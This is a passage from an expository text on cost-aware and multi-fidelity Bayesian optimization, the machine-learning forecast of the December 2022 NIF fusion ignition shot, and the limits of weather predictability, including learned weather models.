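In the run that Marco and colleagues describe in detail, the algorithm began with nine simulations, which located the unstable controllers without a real fall. It then ran one trial on the physical robot, went back to the simulator for three more evaluations, and ran a second trial. By then its estimate of the best controller had settled, and it stopped. A final check on the robot gave that controller a cost of 0.0194. The common practice of simulating first and then working only on the robot would not have allowed the return to the simulator after the first trial.

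They ran this algorithm ten times and compared it with ten runs of ordinary Entropy Search, which used only real trials.

| | Simulator and machine | Machine only |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials per run | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Simulations per run | 11.9 | 0 |
| Runs ending with an unstable controller | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The controllers found with the simulator's help were 33% better on average. Much of that difference must come from the four failures, each of which was assigned a fixed cost of 0.06, about three times that of the controller in the run above. The simulator saved only a modest amount of time. Runs with it used 23% fewer real trials on average, but evaluation still took about 93 seconds including the simulations, compared with 105 seconds without the simulator. Preventing failures is a better argument for using the simulator, although ten runs per method are too few to estimate the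 failure rates precisely.

The count excludes the initial experiments that Marco and colleagues used to choose the variances and other settings of the Gaussian processes, which they then held fixed. Someone starting with a new robot would have to run these experiments too. Theory alone would not have been enough, because the controller that would be best if the machine were perfectly linear performed very poorly on the real one.

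### When gain per unit of cost fails

Astudillo, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs* that the most popular rule for choosing whatever gives the most gain per unit of cost can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Such rules are still widely used, and *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) counts several of them among current methods for combining sources that differ in cost.

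That version uses *expected improvement*, the average gain over the best result so far, with a worse result counted as zero gain. The Othello program valued searching below a rival move in the same way. The proof needs only two kinds of option, and higher values are now better. Suppose the best result so far is 0 and the budget is 1.1. There are 110 small options, each using 0.01 of the budget, whose values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. One large option uses the whole budget, and its value has a standard deviation of 1. All the values are independent.

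For a normal distribution centred on the current best, the expected improvement is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. Each low-cost option therefore has an expected improvement of 0.004 for a cost of 0.01, or 0.4 per unit of cost. The high-cost option has an expected improvement of 0.4 for a cost of 1.1, or 0.36 per unit. The rule picks a low-cost option, which leaves too little budget for the high-cost one, so it spends the rest on low-cost options. The best of all 110 has an expected value of at most 0.031, compared with 0.4 from the high-cost option, so the rule achieves less than a thirteenth of what was available. If there are instead 1,100 low-cost options, each with a cost and standard deviation of 0.001, it achieves less than a hundredth. Reducing their cost and standard deviation further can bring the ratio arbitrarily close to zero.

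The rule fails because the gains don't add up. A search for the best design keeps only the best one found, but the rule counts each low-effort option's improvement on the current best, although the next result will probably make that improvement irrelevant. Choosing by value per unit of weight works fairly well for packing a knapsack because every item chosen is kept. If that selection is compared with taking only the single most valuable item, the better of the two always has at least half of the best possible total value.

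Ignoring cost is no safer, as Astudillo and colleagues show by changing the example so that the cheap options have a standard deviation of 0.99. Using plain expected improvement would then put the whole budget into the expensive option for an expected gain of 0.4, when the best of the 110 cheap options would have averaged about 2.5.

The proof doesn't apply directly to the balancing robot, since Marco and colleagues measured gain by entropy and set no fixed budget, but the same problem can occur. A fast enough simulator can keep offering the most gain per second while contributing almost nothing to the final choice, and with a limited budget this could use up what was needed for a decisive trial. Astudillo and colleagues propose an algorithm that plans several evaluations ahead within the remaining budget. It did better than existing methods on a variety of problems, but planning ahead takes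 much more computation.

### An index for deciding what to open next

Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, offer a rule that is easier to compute, taken from a problem the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. You face several closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and a known probability distribution for the reward inside. You can open as many as you like, but you keep only the best reward.

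Weitzman's solution gives each box an index g, which is the reward you would need to have in hand already for opening the box to be exactly not worth it:

expected improvement of the box over g = cost of opening the box

You open the box with the highest index first, and stop when your best reward is at least as high as every remaining index.

Suppose box A costs 20 to open and contains 100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Its index g solves 0.5 × (100 − g) = 20, so g = 60. Box B costs 5 and contains 50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so its index is 43.75. If you start with nothing, opening B gains 40 on average, or 8 per unit of cost, while opening A gains only 2.5 per unit. Under a rule based on gain per unit of cost, you therefore open B first. Even if B contains 50, a 0.5 chance of gaining another 50 is worth the 20 it costs to open A, so you always open both boxes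 and average 45 after costs. If you instead open A first, since it has the higher index, half the time you find 100 and don't need to pay for B, so you average 47.5.

The index also depends on how high the costs are overall. It favours options with a wide range of possible outcomes when costs are low and safer options when costs are high. Expected improvement per unit of cost, by contrast, picks the same option whether every option costs 0.0001 or 1,000,000, which Xie and colleagues call "somewhat peculiar". To handle a budget, they multiply all the costs by a constant, which must be larger for a smaller budget. In the example from Astudillo and colleagues, a constant of 0.1 gives the high-cost option an index of 0.85 and each low-cost option an index of 0.009, so the rule correctly picks the high-cost option.

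Weitzman's proof of optimality requires that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, so it doesn't cover Bayesian optimization, which predicts untried settings from tried ones. Xie and colleagues recalculate the indices from the surrogate model after every result. In their experiments, the index matched or beat the strongest competing methods on most problems of medium difficulty and did about as well as they did on very easy and very hard ones.

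### Knowing when to stop

Many Bayesian optimization programs run for a fixed number of evaluations or until the best result hasn't changed for a while. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) derive a better rule from Weitzman's. Under their rule, the program stops when no remaining option has an expected improvement greater than its cost. The user has to express improvement and cost in the same units. For example, if a user is willing to spend 1,000 seconds to raise a program's accuracy by 0.01, each second counts as 0.00001 of accuracy.

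They prove that, when the program also chooses its evaluations by the index or by expected improvement per unit of cost, its expected result after subtracting costs is no worse than if it had stopped after the first evaluation. This holds because the program makes each later evaluation only if the expected improvement is at least the cost. The guarantee is weak, since it doesn't limit how far the program can fall short of the best policy, but many combinations of search and stopping rules failed to meet even this standard in their tests.

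On a benchmark where the task was to choose the settings for training a neural network, the stopping rule was competitive on about three quarters of the 35 datasets. Most of the exceptions were small. Xie and colleagues had to forbid stopping during the first 20 evaluations, because the surrogate changes a lot while it has little data.

The rule accounts for only the next evaluation. That is enough in Weitzman's problem, where opening a box reveals everything about it, but with noisy trials the rule can end the search too early, as other one-step rules do. Simulations fit Weitzman's problem even less well, because opening a box secures the reward inside, while a good simulated score only gives the engineer a reason to try the controller on the robot. Xie and colleagues leave extending the rule to sources of different accuracy for later work.

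### Measuring the world to correct the simulator

So far the experiments have tested candidate designs, but an experiment can also measure an input that the simulator needs. For example, a shop's simulator may calculate profits perfectly and still recommend the wrong order if someone enters the wrong level of demand.

*Bayesian Optimisation vs. Input Uncertainty Reduction* (Ungredda, Pearce and Branke, 2020) uses the example of a newspaper seller who buys each copy for 3, sells it for 5 and throws away unsold copies. Demand averages 40 copies a day with a variance of 10, but the seller doesn't know the average. The best order is about 39 copies, which earns about 74 a day. A seller who believed the average was 60 would order 59 and earn about 22.

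Their algorithm can run the simulator for some order and level of demand, or look up another day's past sales. At each step it calculates how much each action should raise the expected profit of the order it would recommend, divides that by the action's cost, and takes the action with the highest result. They compared it with plans that collect a fixed number of sales records first and use the rest of a budget of 50 samples on simulation. The algorithm did about as well as the best of these plans, without anyone having to know in advance which plan was best. Collecting more than 30 records left too few simulations to find a good order, and the algorithm consistently avoided doing so.

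In a second test, the researchers were surprised to find that the best plan collected less data when the simulator had two unknown inputs instead of one. They attribute this to the surrogate needing more simulations to cover the larger space created by a second input.

Real data often costs much more than this test assumed. *Ranking and Selection with Simultaneous Input Data Collection* (2025) assumes that collecting input data usually costs far more than running simulations, and plans the data collection as if simulation error were zero. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) puts data collection and simulation under one budget, and works out how to split it when the simulator has several uncertain inputs.

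Ungredda and colleagues assume that the simulator is right once its inputs are right. No amount of input data would reveal a mistake in its equations, such as a missing source of friction in the simulated cart. To find such a mistake, an engineer needs trials of the whole system and an error term like the one Marco and colleagues used.

### When a cheap source makes things worse

A search that uses a poor simulator can do worse than one that uses none. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, report that this happens with existing algorithms when an approximate source, such as a simulator, is inaccurate. They propose a safeguard that, with high probability, limits how much worse the search can do than one that ignores the approximate source.

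In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) measured when cheap sources produce a saving in chemistry, compared with a search that uses only the expensive source. They describe a source's accuracy by R², which is 1 if it predicts the expensive source's results perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

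| Problem | Cost of cheap source (expensive = 1) | R² | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous materials | 0.065 | 0.98 | 68% |
| Energy of dissolving a molecule | 0.1 | 0.88 | 59% |
| Polarizability of a molecule | 0.167 | 0.99 | 56% |
| Polarizability, with a worse cheap source | 0.5 | 0.49 | 7% |

The last row gives the result for a rule that seeks information about the best value. With a rule based on expected improvement, the saving was −100%, so using the cheap source was much worse than ignoring it. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues suggest considering a cheap source if it costs less than a tenth as much as the expensive one and has an R² above 0.8. These are rough limits. The team chose the three chemistry problems because each had a good cheap source, and in the last row they made the source both less accurate and more expensive, so we can't tell from that row which change made the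 result worse. Accuracy and cost both mattered when they varied them separately on artificial test functions.

Later work supports the general pattern. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of automated laboratories that choose their own experiments, concludes that evaluations requiring fewer resources speed up discovery when they are informative enough for the resources they use. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (2026) compares several surrogates that combine a small set of accurate data with four times as much data that takes fewer resources to collect. When the sources agreed closely, all of these surrogates predicted better than one trained without the extra data. When the extra data was useless, a model with explicit error terms did only slightly worse than the surrogate trained without it. This is good evidence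 for the error-term approach, although the comparison covers prediction accuracy and not the total resources a search uses.

Overall agreement between the sources may not be the right thing to measure in larger problems. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that standard Gaussian processes work poorly when designs have many dimensions, as molecules do. It tests the idea that success in such problems depends more on whether the surrogate model learns a useful description of the designs than on how well the results from the less accurate and more accurate sources correlate.

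In *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2025), Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues tuned vehicle controllers with simulations and very few real experiments. They followed the car industry's usual order and ran no new simulations once real testing had begun, so a simulator can be useful even without the free switching that Marco and colleagues allowed. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) recommends simulation for finding a safe starting point, but warns against fitting a controller too closely to the simulator's version of the physics. Engineers usually can't tell beforehand how large that danger is. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues suggest using the first few evaluations from both sources to check whether the less accurate one improves predictions of the more accurate one, which means running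 some real experiments before knowing whether the simulator is worth using.

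## A fusion experiment predicted before it was run

Marco and colleagues could try a controller on their robot in 30 seconds. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs only about ten full-scale fusion experiments a year, according to *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023). The facility cost $3.5 billion, and changing part of a target can take several months. Before the experiment of 5 December 2022, a Livermore team that included the physicists Brian Spears and Kelli Humbird used simulations and the results of earlier experiments to estimate the probability that it would succeed.

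### What ignition requires

In each experiment, or shot, 192 laser beams enter a gold cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. Its walls heat up and emit x-rays, which blast away the surface of a diamond capsule about 2 millimetres across. The recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward and compresses the fuel inside it, a frozen mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the centre becomes hot and dense enough, hydrogen nuclei fuse into helium and release neutrons. The helium nuclei heat the fuel around them, which then fuses as well.

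Livermore counts a shot as *ignition* if the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy delivered to the target. This leaves out the roughly 300 megajoules of electricity needed to fire the laser.

Because the reaction heats its own fuel, a small loss of heat or symmetry can greatly reduce the energy released (the *yield*). A shot in August 2021 yielded 1.35 megajoules from about 1.9 megajoules of laser light, but repeats of the same design yielded only 0.43 to 0.7. Even bacterium-sized pits in the diamond can affect the yield. For the December 2022 shot, the designers raised the laser energy to 2.05 megajoules and made the capsule thicker, because simulations had shown that a thicker capsule would keep the fuel hotter and cleaner. The shot yielded 3.15 megajoules.

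### From simulations to a probability

Physicists could already explain most shots afterwards. In *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments*, Humbird writes that simulations often match the data well after someone tunes uncertain inputs, such as how unevenly the x-rays hit the capsule. To predict a shot, the team needed to know beforehand what was likely to go wrong.

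Spears and colleagues, who published the full account in *Science* in 2025, began with a physics code called HYDRA, which calculates how the capsule heats up, moves and burns. They ran about 150,000 simulations, varying eight inputs that stand for possible flaws, including the timing of the shock waves, the unevenness of the x-rays and the amount of capsule material that mixes into the fuel.

The team then had to work out which flaws had affected the earlier shots. Bayesian inference does this by trying many combinations of the eight inputs and giving more weight to those whose simulated results match the measurements, including the number of neutrons, the temperature and the shape of the hot fuel. This takes about a million evaluations, far too many for HYDRA, so the team fitted a neural network to the simulations as a surrogate model that estimates HYDRA's results almost instantly.

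For each earlier shot, the inference produced a range of plausible flaws. The team combined the ranges for the August 2021 shot and its repeats into one probability distribution, which Humbird called "a distribution of things that go wrong" in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. It describes how much the flaws vary when NIF fires the same design again.

The new design had a different capsule and more laser energy, so the team also had to update the surrogate. Training a new one would have needed about 30,000 more simulations, and the team might have had only two weeks. Kruse, Kur and colleagues explain in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations* that the team instead ran a small set of simulations of the new design at carefully chosen points. The team used these to partly retrain the existing network, a technique called transfer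 learning.

Finally, they drew many combinations of flaws from the distribution and used the surrogate to calculate a yield for each. If 4,800 of 10,000 combinations yield more than 2.05 megajoules, the probability of ignition is 48%.

According to Gizmodo, the statistical analysis took over 30 million processor hours, which is about 3,400 years of work for a single processor.

The Livermore team put the uncertainty into the simulator's inputs, whereas Marco and colleagues added an error term to their robot's simulated score. Physicists can then simulate how a thicker capsule responds to the same uneven x-rays, while a correction to the final yield of an old design would help little in predicting the yield of a new one. The drawback is that the inference can explain a low yield only by the eight flaws it includes. If HYDRA leaves out something else that lowers the yield, the physicists may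 attribute the loss to mixing, and their forecast for a new design will be wrong if the missing effect changes differently from mixing.

### Which number came before the shot?

Different accounts give different probabilities.

| Account | December 2022 design | August 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore's own article on the forecast | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Kustowski and colleagues | 48% | 7% |
| Spears and colleagues | 74% | about 0.5% |

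The first row comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, which describes the forecast as "essentially a coin flip". The team showed the forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. About a week afterward, the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, told a press conference that the predictions had put the chance of ignition at "better than 50%", as FedScoop reported in *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

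The 74% probably comes from a later version of the model. Humbird told Gizmodo that changes to the model's physics after the original forecast had raised the figure from 50% to 70%. Those changes may have had good physical reasons, but a model revised after its makers know the result deserves less credit for matching it. The estimate for the older design changed even more, from 17.3% to about 0.5%. In every version the new design was much more likely to ignite than the older one, but the ratio ranges from about 3 to about 150.

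### How much one success can show

Suppose one forecaster gives the shot a 74% chance of ignition and another gives it 50%. If the shot ignites, the result favours the first forecaster by only 0.74/0.50, or about 1.5 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should then give the first about a 60% chance of being right. If the true chance of ignition is 74%, it would take about 25 independent repeats, on average, for the evidence to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. At ten full-scale shots a year, that would take two and a half years, even if every shot were a repeat of this one.

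One success is better evidence against someone who expected no improvement. If a sceptic had given the new design the same 7% chance of ignition as the old one, ignition would favour the team's forecast of 48% by about 7 to 1. A failure would have favoured the sceptic by less than 2 to 1, because the team had also put the chance of failure at 52%.

The team also predicted the size of the yield. Spears recalled that the result was towards the upper end of the range that the model had given a 50% probability. That is a somewhat stricter test than whether the shot ignited, but a correct model would pass it only half the time, and a wrong one could easily pass it too. Humbird likewise said in Livermore's article that one good prediction doesn't validate a model.

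It isn't clear that the forecast changed any decision about this shot. FedScoop reports that the designers used traditional methods and that machine learning was used only for the prediction. Preparations were well under way by the time the team finished its analysis in late November. If the laboratory would have fired the laser whatever the model predicted, the forecast had no decision value for that shot. The earlier simulations did have decision value, because they led the designers to thicken the capsule.

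A forecast is more useful when there are several designs to choose from. Kustowski and colleagues compared untested designs, giving one an 83% chance of ignition and another a 93% chance. The middle half of the predicted yields ran from 2.8 to 7.3 megajoules for the first design and from 6.0 to 9.9 megajoules for the second. Because so few shots are available, such a comparison could easily determine which design NIF tries first.

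### The shots that followed

The next few months looked bad for the forecast. Bloomberg (2023) reported in July that the laboratory had tried eight similar experiments since December without reaching ignition. If these had been true repeats, each with a 48% chance of ignition, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 190. With a 74% chance each, it would have been about 1 in 48,000.

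The researchers changed something each time, though, so these weren't true repeats. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility earns its name for a second time* (2023) reports that they deliberately used poor capsules in several shots to study how implosions fail. In one shot, described in Scientific American's *This Pioneering Nuclear Fusion Lab Is Gearing Up to Break More Records*, the capsule was thicker on one side than the other. Simulations suggested that adjusting the beams could compensate for the unevenness. Nobody expected the shot to match the December result, but it yielded only 4% as much, less than the researchers had predicted.

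On 30 July 2023, the laboratory repeated the December experiment with a better capsule and got a yield of 3.88 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) counts eight ignitions by late May 2025. Yields still vary a lot. Brunton (2026) lists two shots from early 2025 that each used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy but yielded 5.0 and 8.6 megajoules.

The chance of ignition depends so much on the capsule that a simple success rate can't test the forecast. A fairer test is to make a new forecast for each shot, using what the team knows about that shot. Kustowski and colleagues did this during 2023 and concluded that later shots at the higher laser energy had validated their predictions. That is better evidence than the December success alone. However, it comes from the people who built the model, and they describe the later shots as only the beginning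 of a validation set. In a later summary of the work, Humbird still called truly predictive models a challenge.

### Physics codes, past shots or both?

The codes had a poor record on their own. Physicists expected NIF to reach ignition soon after it was completed in 2009. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) recounts that, after decades of design work, designers expected yields of one to tens of megajoules from the first campaign. They also believed that a high predicted yield meant a large margin against failure, but the experiments proved them wrong. *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* counts more than 120 of these shots over eight years, none of which ignited.

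In a 2016 analysis that Kustowski and colleagues reproduce, Daniel Clark and colleagues simulated a perfectly symmetrical version of a March 2012 shot and got about 80 times as many neutrons as the real one had produced. When they added the known flaws, including uneven x-rays and the thin membrane that holds the capsule in place, and simulated the implosion in three dimensions, they got only 1.4 times the measured number. The code had most of the relevant physics, but the designers hadn't known how large the flaws would be.

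Past shots alone wouldn't have been enough either. A bell curve fitted to the yields of the August 2021 shot and its repeats would have described only that design, not the effect of a thicker capsule or more laser energy. All of those yields were also below the threshold for ignition, so forecasting ignition required a theory of what happens above it.

The forecast therefore needed both earlier shots, which showed how much tends to go wrong, and the codes, which predicted how those problems would affect a different capsule. Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues report in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* that combining the two kinds of data gave a better constrained and more physical prediction. The network and the statistics made it possible to combine the codes and the measurements in the time available, but added no physics of their own.

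Calibration has not removed all the errors in the codes. *Recent Advances in Hohlraum Physics* reports that simulations can now predict the moment of peak fusion to within 100 trillionths of a second, but still get the shape of the implosion wrong. In *Integrated Radiation-Magneto-Hydrodynamic Simulations of Magnetized Burning Plasmas. I. Magnetizing Ignition-Class Designs (2026)*, a simulation tuned to match the December 2022 shot gives a yield of 4.6 megajoules, compared with the measured yield of about 3.2.

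### Does the experiment outrank the simulation?

Roush argues that experiments have the advantage when something unknown affects the answer, and the December shot fits that argument. The shot used the real capsule with all its defects, including any nobody had noticed, while the simulation could include only the defects the team had thought of. If the forecast had been 99% and the detectors had found almost no neutrons, nobody would have believed the forecast.

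Other philosophers doubt that the two methods differ so sharply. Margaret Morrison argued in 2009 that some simulations should count as measurements, because ordinary measurement also relies on models to turn an instrument's readings into a quantity. NIF's detectors, for example, count neutrons, and physicists use theory to convert the count into megajoules. Eric Winsberg, also in 2009, argued that the methods differ in how researchers justify their conclusions. Experimenters argue that the object in the laboratory is the same kind of thing as the target, while researchers who run simulations argue that their model is a good one. Winsberg thinks neither argument is automatically stronger.

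Morrison's point seems right, but it doesn't make the two methods equally reliable here. The conversion from neutrons to energy uses well-tested physics, and the laboratory checked it against independent instruments before announcing the result. The forecast depended on much less certain assumptions about mixing and symmetry.

The choice of question matters more. The shot settled whether that particular capsule would ignite, but not how often the design would. The team's distribution of flaws, drawn from several shots, may well be a better guide to that than a single success. The shot also didn't fully explain why the capsule ignited, because instruments can't record everything inside a tiny implosion. Physicists use simulations to fill in the rest. Roush's condition that both methods address the same question therefore excludes much of what Livermore uses simulation for.

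### Maintaining weapons without exploding them

NIF's main purpose is to help maintain nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Its laboratories now have to judge whether ageing or modified warheads would still work without setting one off. Roush's comparison doesn't help them choose a method, because they can't run the experiment that would answer the question directly.

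They rely instead on simulations, which they check against records of the old tests, and on inspections of stored weapons and many smaller experiments. The old tests show how complete weapons behaved, so a code that can't reproduce their results is missing something. The smaller experiments supply data on parts of the problem. In subcritical experiments, scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. NIF produces some of the extreme temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion in a tiny volume, and its data help scientists judge whether decades of ageing would affect a weapon.

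Ignition shots also help researchers assess whether weapons would survive and function under hostile conditions, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Brunton reports that one recent shot supported this kind of certification for the W87-1, a warhead under development.

None of these experiments tests a whole weapon, and the old tests are a weaker guide to warheads that differ more from the ones tested. NIF's first decade shows how badly experts can misjudge a system they have simulated for years but never seen work. But weapons developers can check their codes against hundreds of full-scale explosions, a major advantage over NIF's designers in that decade, who had no igniting shot to learn from.

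## Weather forecasting and the limits of physical prediction

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, whereas Livermore's physicists could check theirs against a full-scale shot about ten times a year. After decades of daily checks, weather simulators are among the most thoroughly tested in science, but their forecasts of day-to-day weather still become useless after a week or two. This is partly because the simulators have faults and partly because the atmosphere magnifies any error in their starting data.

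A forecast begins with an *analysis*, an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere that combines recent observations with the previous forecast. A simulator then steps this state forward in time. Forecasters can't run an experiment on next Tuesday's weather, so they get information from outside the simulator by observing the present. A weather service can buy more observations, from satellites, balloons and aircraft, or more computing.

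### What a better start is worth

The atmosphere is *chaotic*: two almost identical states grow apart exponentially, until they are no more alike than two days picked at random from the same season. Suppose an error doubles every d days, and a forecast is useless once its error passes some threshold. If forecasters cut the starting error by a factor of k, it has to double log₂ k more times to reach the threshold, so the forecast stays useful for longer by

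extra days = d × log₂ k

With a doubling time of d = 3 days, halving the starting error gains 3 days of forecast, cutting it tenfold gains 10, and cutting it a hundredfold gains 20. There is no upper limit to the days gained, but every further 10 days needs another tenfold cut. If instruments make independent errors, averaging four readings halves the error, so a tenfold cut takes a hundred times as many instruments.

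By the end of the 1960s, a leading estimate was that errors in a weather forecast double in three days. *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) recounts how this figure fell from four or five days as models became more realistic. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who did most to establish that weather is chaotic, remarked that halving the errors of observation, which would be expensive but possible, might seem to extend forecasts by three days. But the models behind that estimate left out squalls and thunderstorms, whose errors double in hours or minutes. They included only the average effect of such storms on the larger weather, and treated that effect as certain.

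### Errors that spread from small scales

In 1969 Lorenz worked out what the missing storms would do. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, his argument is based on the premises that errors at small scales spread to larger ones and that errors double faster at smaller scales.

Suppose an error 1,000 km across takes 5 days to spoil a forecast. An error 500 km across first has to spread to 1,000 km, which takes 2.5 days. An error 250 km across needs another 1.25 days before that, and so on. By observing and simulating ever finer detail, forecasters can reach

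5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + ... = 10 days

and no more. The computing bill has no such limit. Halving the spacing of a simulator's grid in all three dimensions gives 8 times as many points, and the program also has to take time steps half as long, so the work increases about 16 times.

| Finest detail | Days gained | Total days | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 500 km | 2.5 | 7.5 | 16 |
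| 250 km | 1.25 | 8.75 | 256 |
| 125 km | 0.63 | 9.38 | 4,096 |
| 62.5 km | 0.31 | 9.69 | 65,536 |

From the third row on, an extra day costs 32 times as much computing as it did one row earlier.

The numbers in this example are only for illustration. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of it for turbulent flow, where an error takes about as long to spread from an eddy as the eddy takes to turn over. Halving an eddy's size cuts this time to about 63% of its previous value, so these times shrink more slowly than those in the table, but their sum is still finite, at about 2.7 times the first. Lorenz concluded in 1969 that for such flows the forecast horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

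The doubling formula applies again at the very smallest scales, where the air's viscosity smooths out the motion, but this doesn't help forecasters. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, Valadão and colleagues' formulas imply that gaining 100 seconds of forecast this way would require cutting the starting error by a factor of roughly 10 to the power 13,700. The random motion of air molecules would swamp any such precision.

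In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) defends the idea of a fixed prediction horizon, which goes well beyond the popular story of a butterfly setting off a tornado. Replying to critics in *Butterfly effects*, Palmer acknowledges that no one has rigorously proved or disproved the idea. The main objection to Lorenz's own calculation is that it used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasizing results for a different kind of turbulence. In some two-dimensional flows, small eddies take as long to turn over as large ones, so the terms of the sum that gives the horizon don't shrink, and the horizon has no limit.

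Even if the horizon exists, today's forecasts may fail because of errors in their starting conditions. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that in simulations of two winter storms, the largest starting errors were at the largest scales. They suggest that these large-scale errors may often be what limits regional forecasts. In that case, better measurements of the large-scale weather are still worth paying for.

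Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite a 2019 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend skilful forecasts for the middle latitudes from around 10 days to about 15. If errors kept doubling every three days, the same cut would add 10 days instead of 5.

### What observations and computing have bought

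In a 1982 paper, Lorenz separated the effects of errors in the starting data from those of faults in the simulator. He used forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for 100 days, made up to ten days ahead. Two forecasts for the same date, one made a day later than the other, are two runs of one simulator from slightly different starts. The difference between them grows only because the simulated atmosphere is chaotic, whereas the difference between a forecast and the actual weather also grows because of the simulator's faults.

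Lorenz found that the second difference grew roughly twice as fast as the first. A better simulator could therefore improve later forecasts a lot, even if the first day's forecast got no better. He estimated that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, and better still if observations also improved. He also gave a pessimistic alternative, in which errors would double in less and less time as simulators became more realistic.

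Forecasts for three to ten days ahead have since improved by about a day per decade, so Lorenz's estimate was roughly right. It is hard to separate the contributions of observations and computing, because weather services also use computing to extract more information from their observations. One common method is to try many adjustments to the starting state, run the simulator forward from each, and keep the state that best fits several hours of measurements.

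Removing a source of data shows what it contributes. When ECMWF left out all aircraft reports in a 2019 test, short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising altitude got up to 15% worse. The contribution of computing is harder to test this way. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports diminishing returns from finer grids in physics-based simulators. A finer grid reduces the simulator's reliance on rough formulas for small-scale weather, but it also simulates small, fast motions whose errors grow quickly.

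The largest recent gain came from a different way of computing forecasts. A learned weather model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of past analyses to predict the next one, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead. ECMWF began running one daily in February 2025, and reported that it was up to 20% better than the physics-based simulator on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Both start from much the same observations of the day, so new measurements can't explain the improvement, though the decades of older measurements used to train the network explain part of it.

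Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation for this accuracy. They trained networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than networks given all the variables at the finest time step. The first group had learned the average effect of the fast variables while avoiding their rapid error growth.

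A real weather model behaved similarly. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, comes in separate versions that step forward by 24 hours, 6, 3 or 1. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. (The 1-hour version also has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up, and this test can't fully separate the two causes.)

Because learned models leave out small scales, they don't reproduce the fast early growth of tiny errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) also found this in four recent models. Forecasters who estimate uncertainty by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions may therefore get too little spread in the results. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing physics also helps explain why these models do badly on unprecedented extremes.

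### Starting states found with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used a learned model to challenge the two-week limit. They took 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, and a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast that divides the globe into one-degree cells, or about 100 km. For each start they ran GraphCast from the standard analysis, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change every number in the starting state to reduce the error. They made a small change in that direction and repeated the process many times. They fitted the first two days of weather, then extended the period by three days at a time, up to 14.

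The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim extended the fitting to 32 days. The resulting predictions of large-scale pressure patterns met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and still had detectable skill at 33 days. On average, the changes to the starting states were no larger than the errors normally found in analyses.

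Nobody could have made these predictions in 2020, because Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the starting states. The predictions show that there are starting states close to the official analysis from which GraphCast follows the real weather for about a month. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that their results don't provide a way to identify one of those states when the forecast is made.

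One of their side experiments suggests how much would carry over to real forecasting. They averaged the changes over all 732 cases and added this average to each original starting state, which reduced the error by only 1–2% over 30 days. One day's correction is also a poor guide to those of the next few days, because the similarity between corrections for temperature or wind fades within a day or two.

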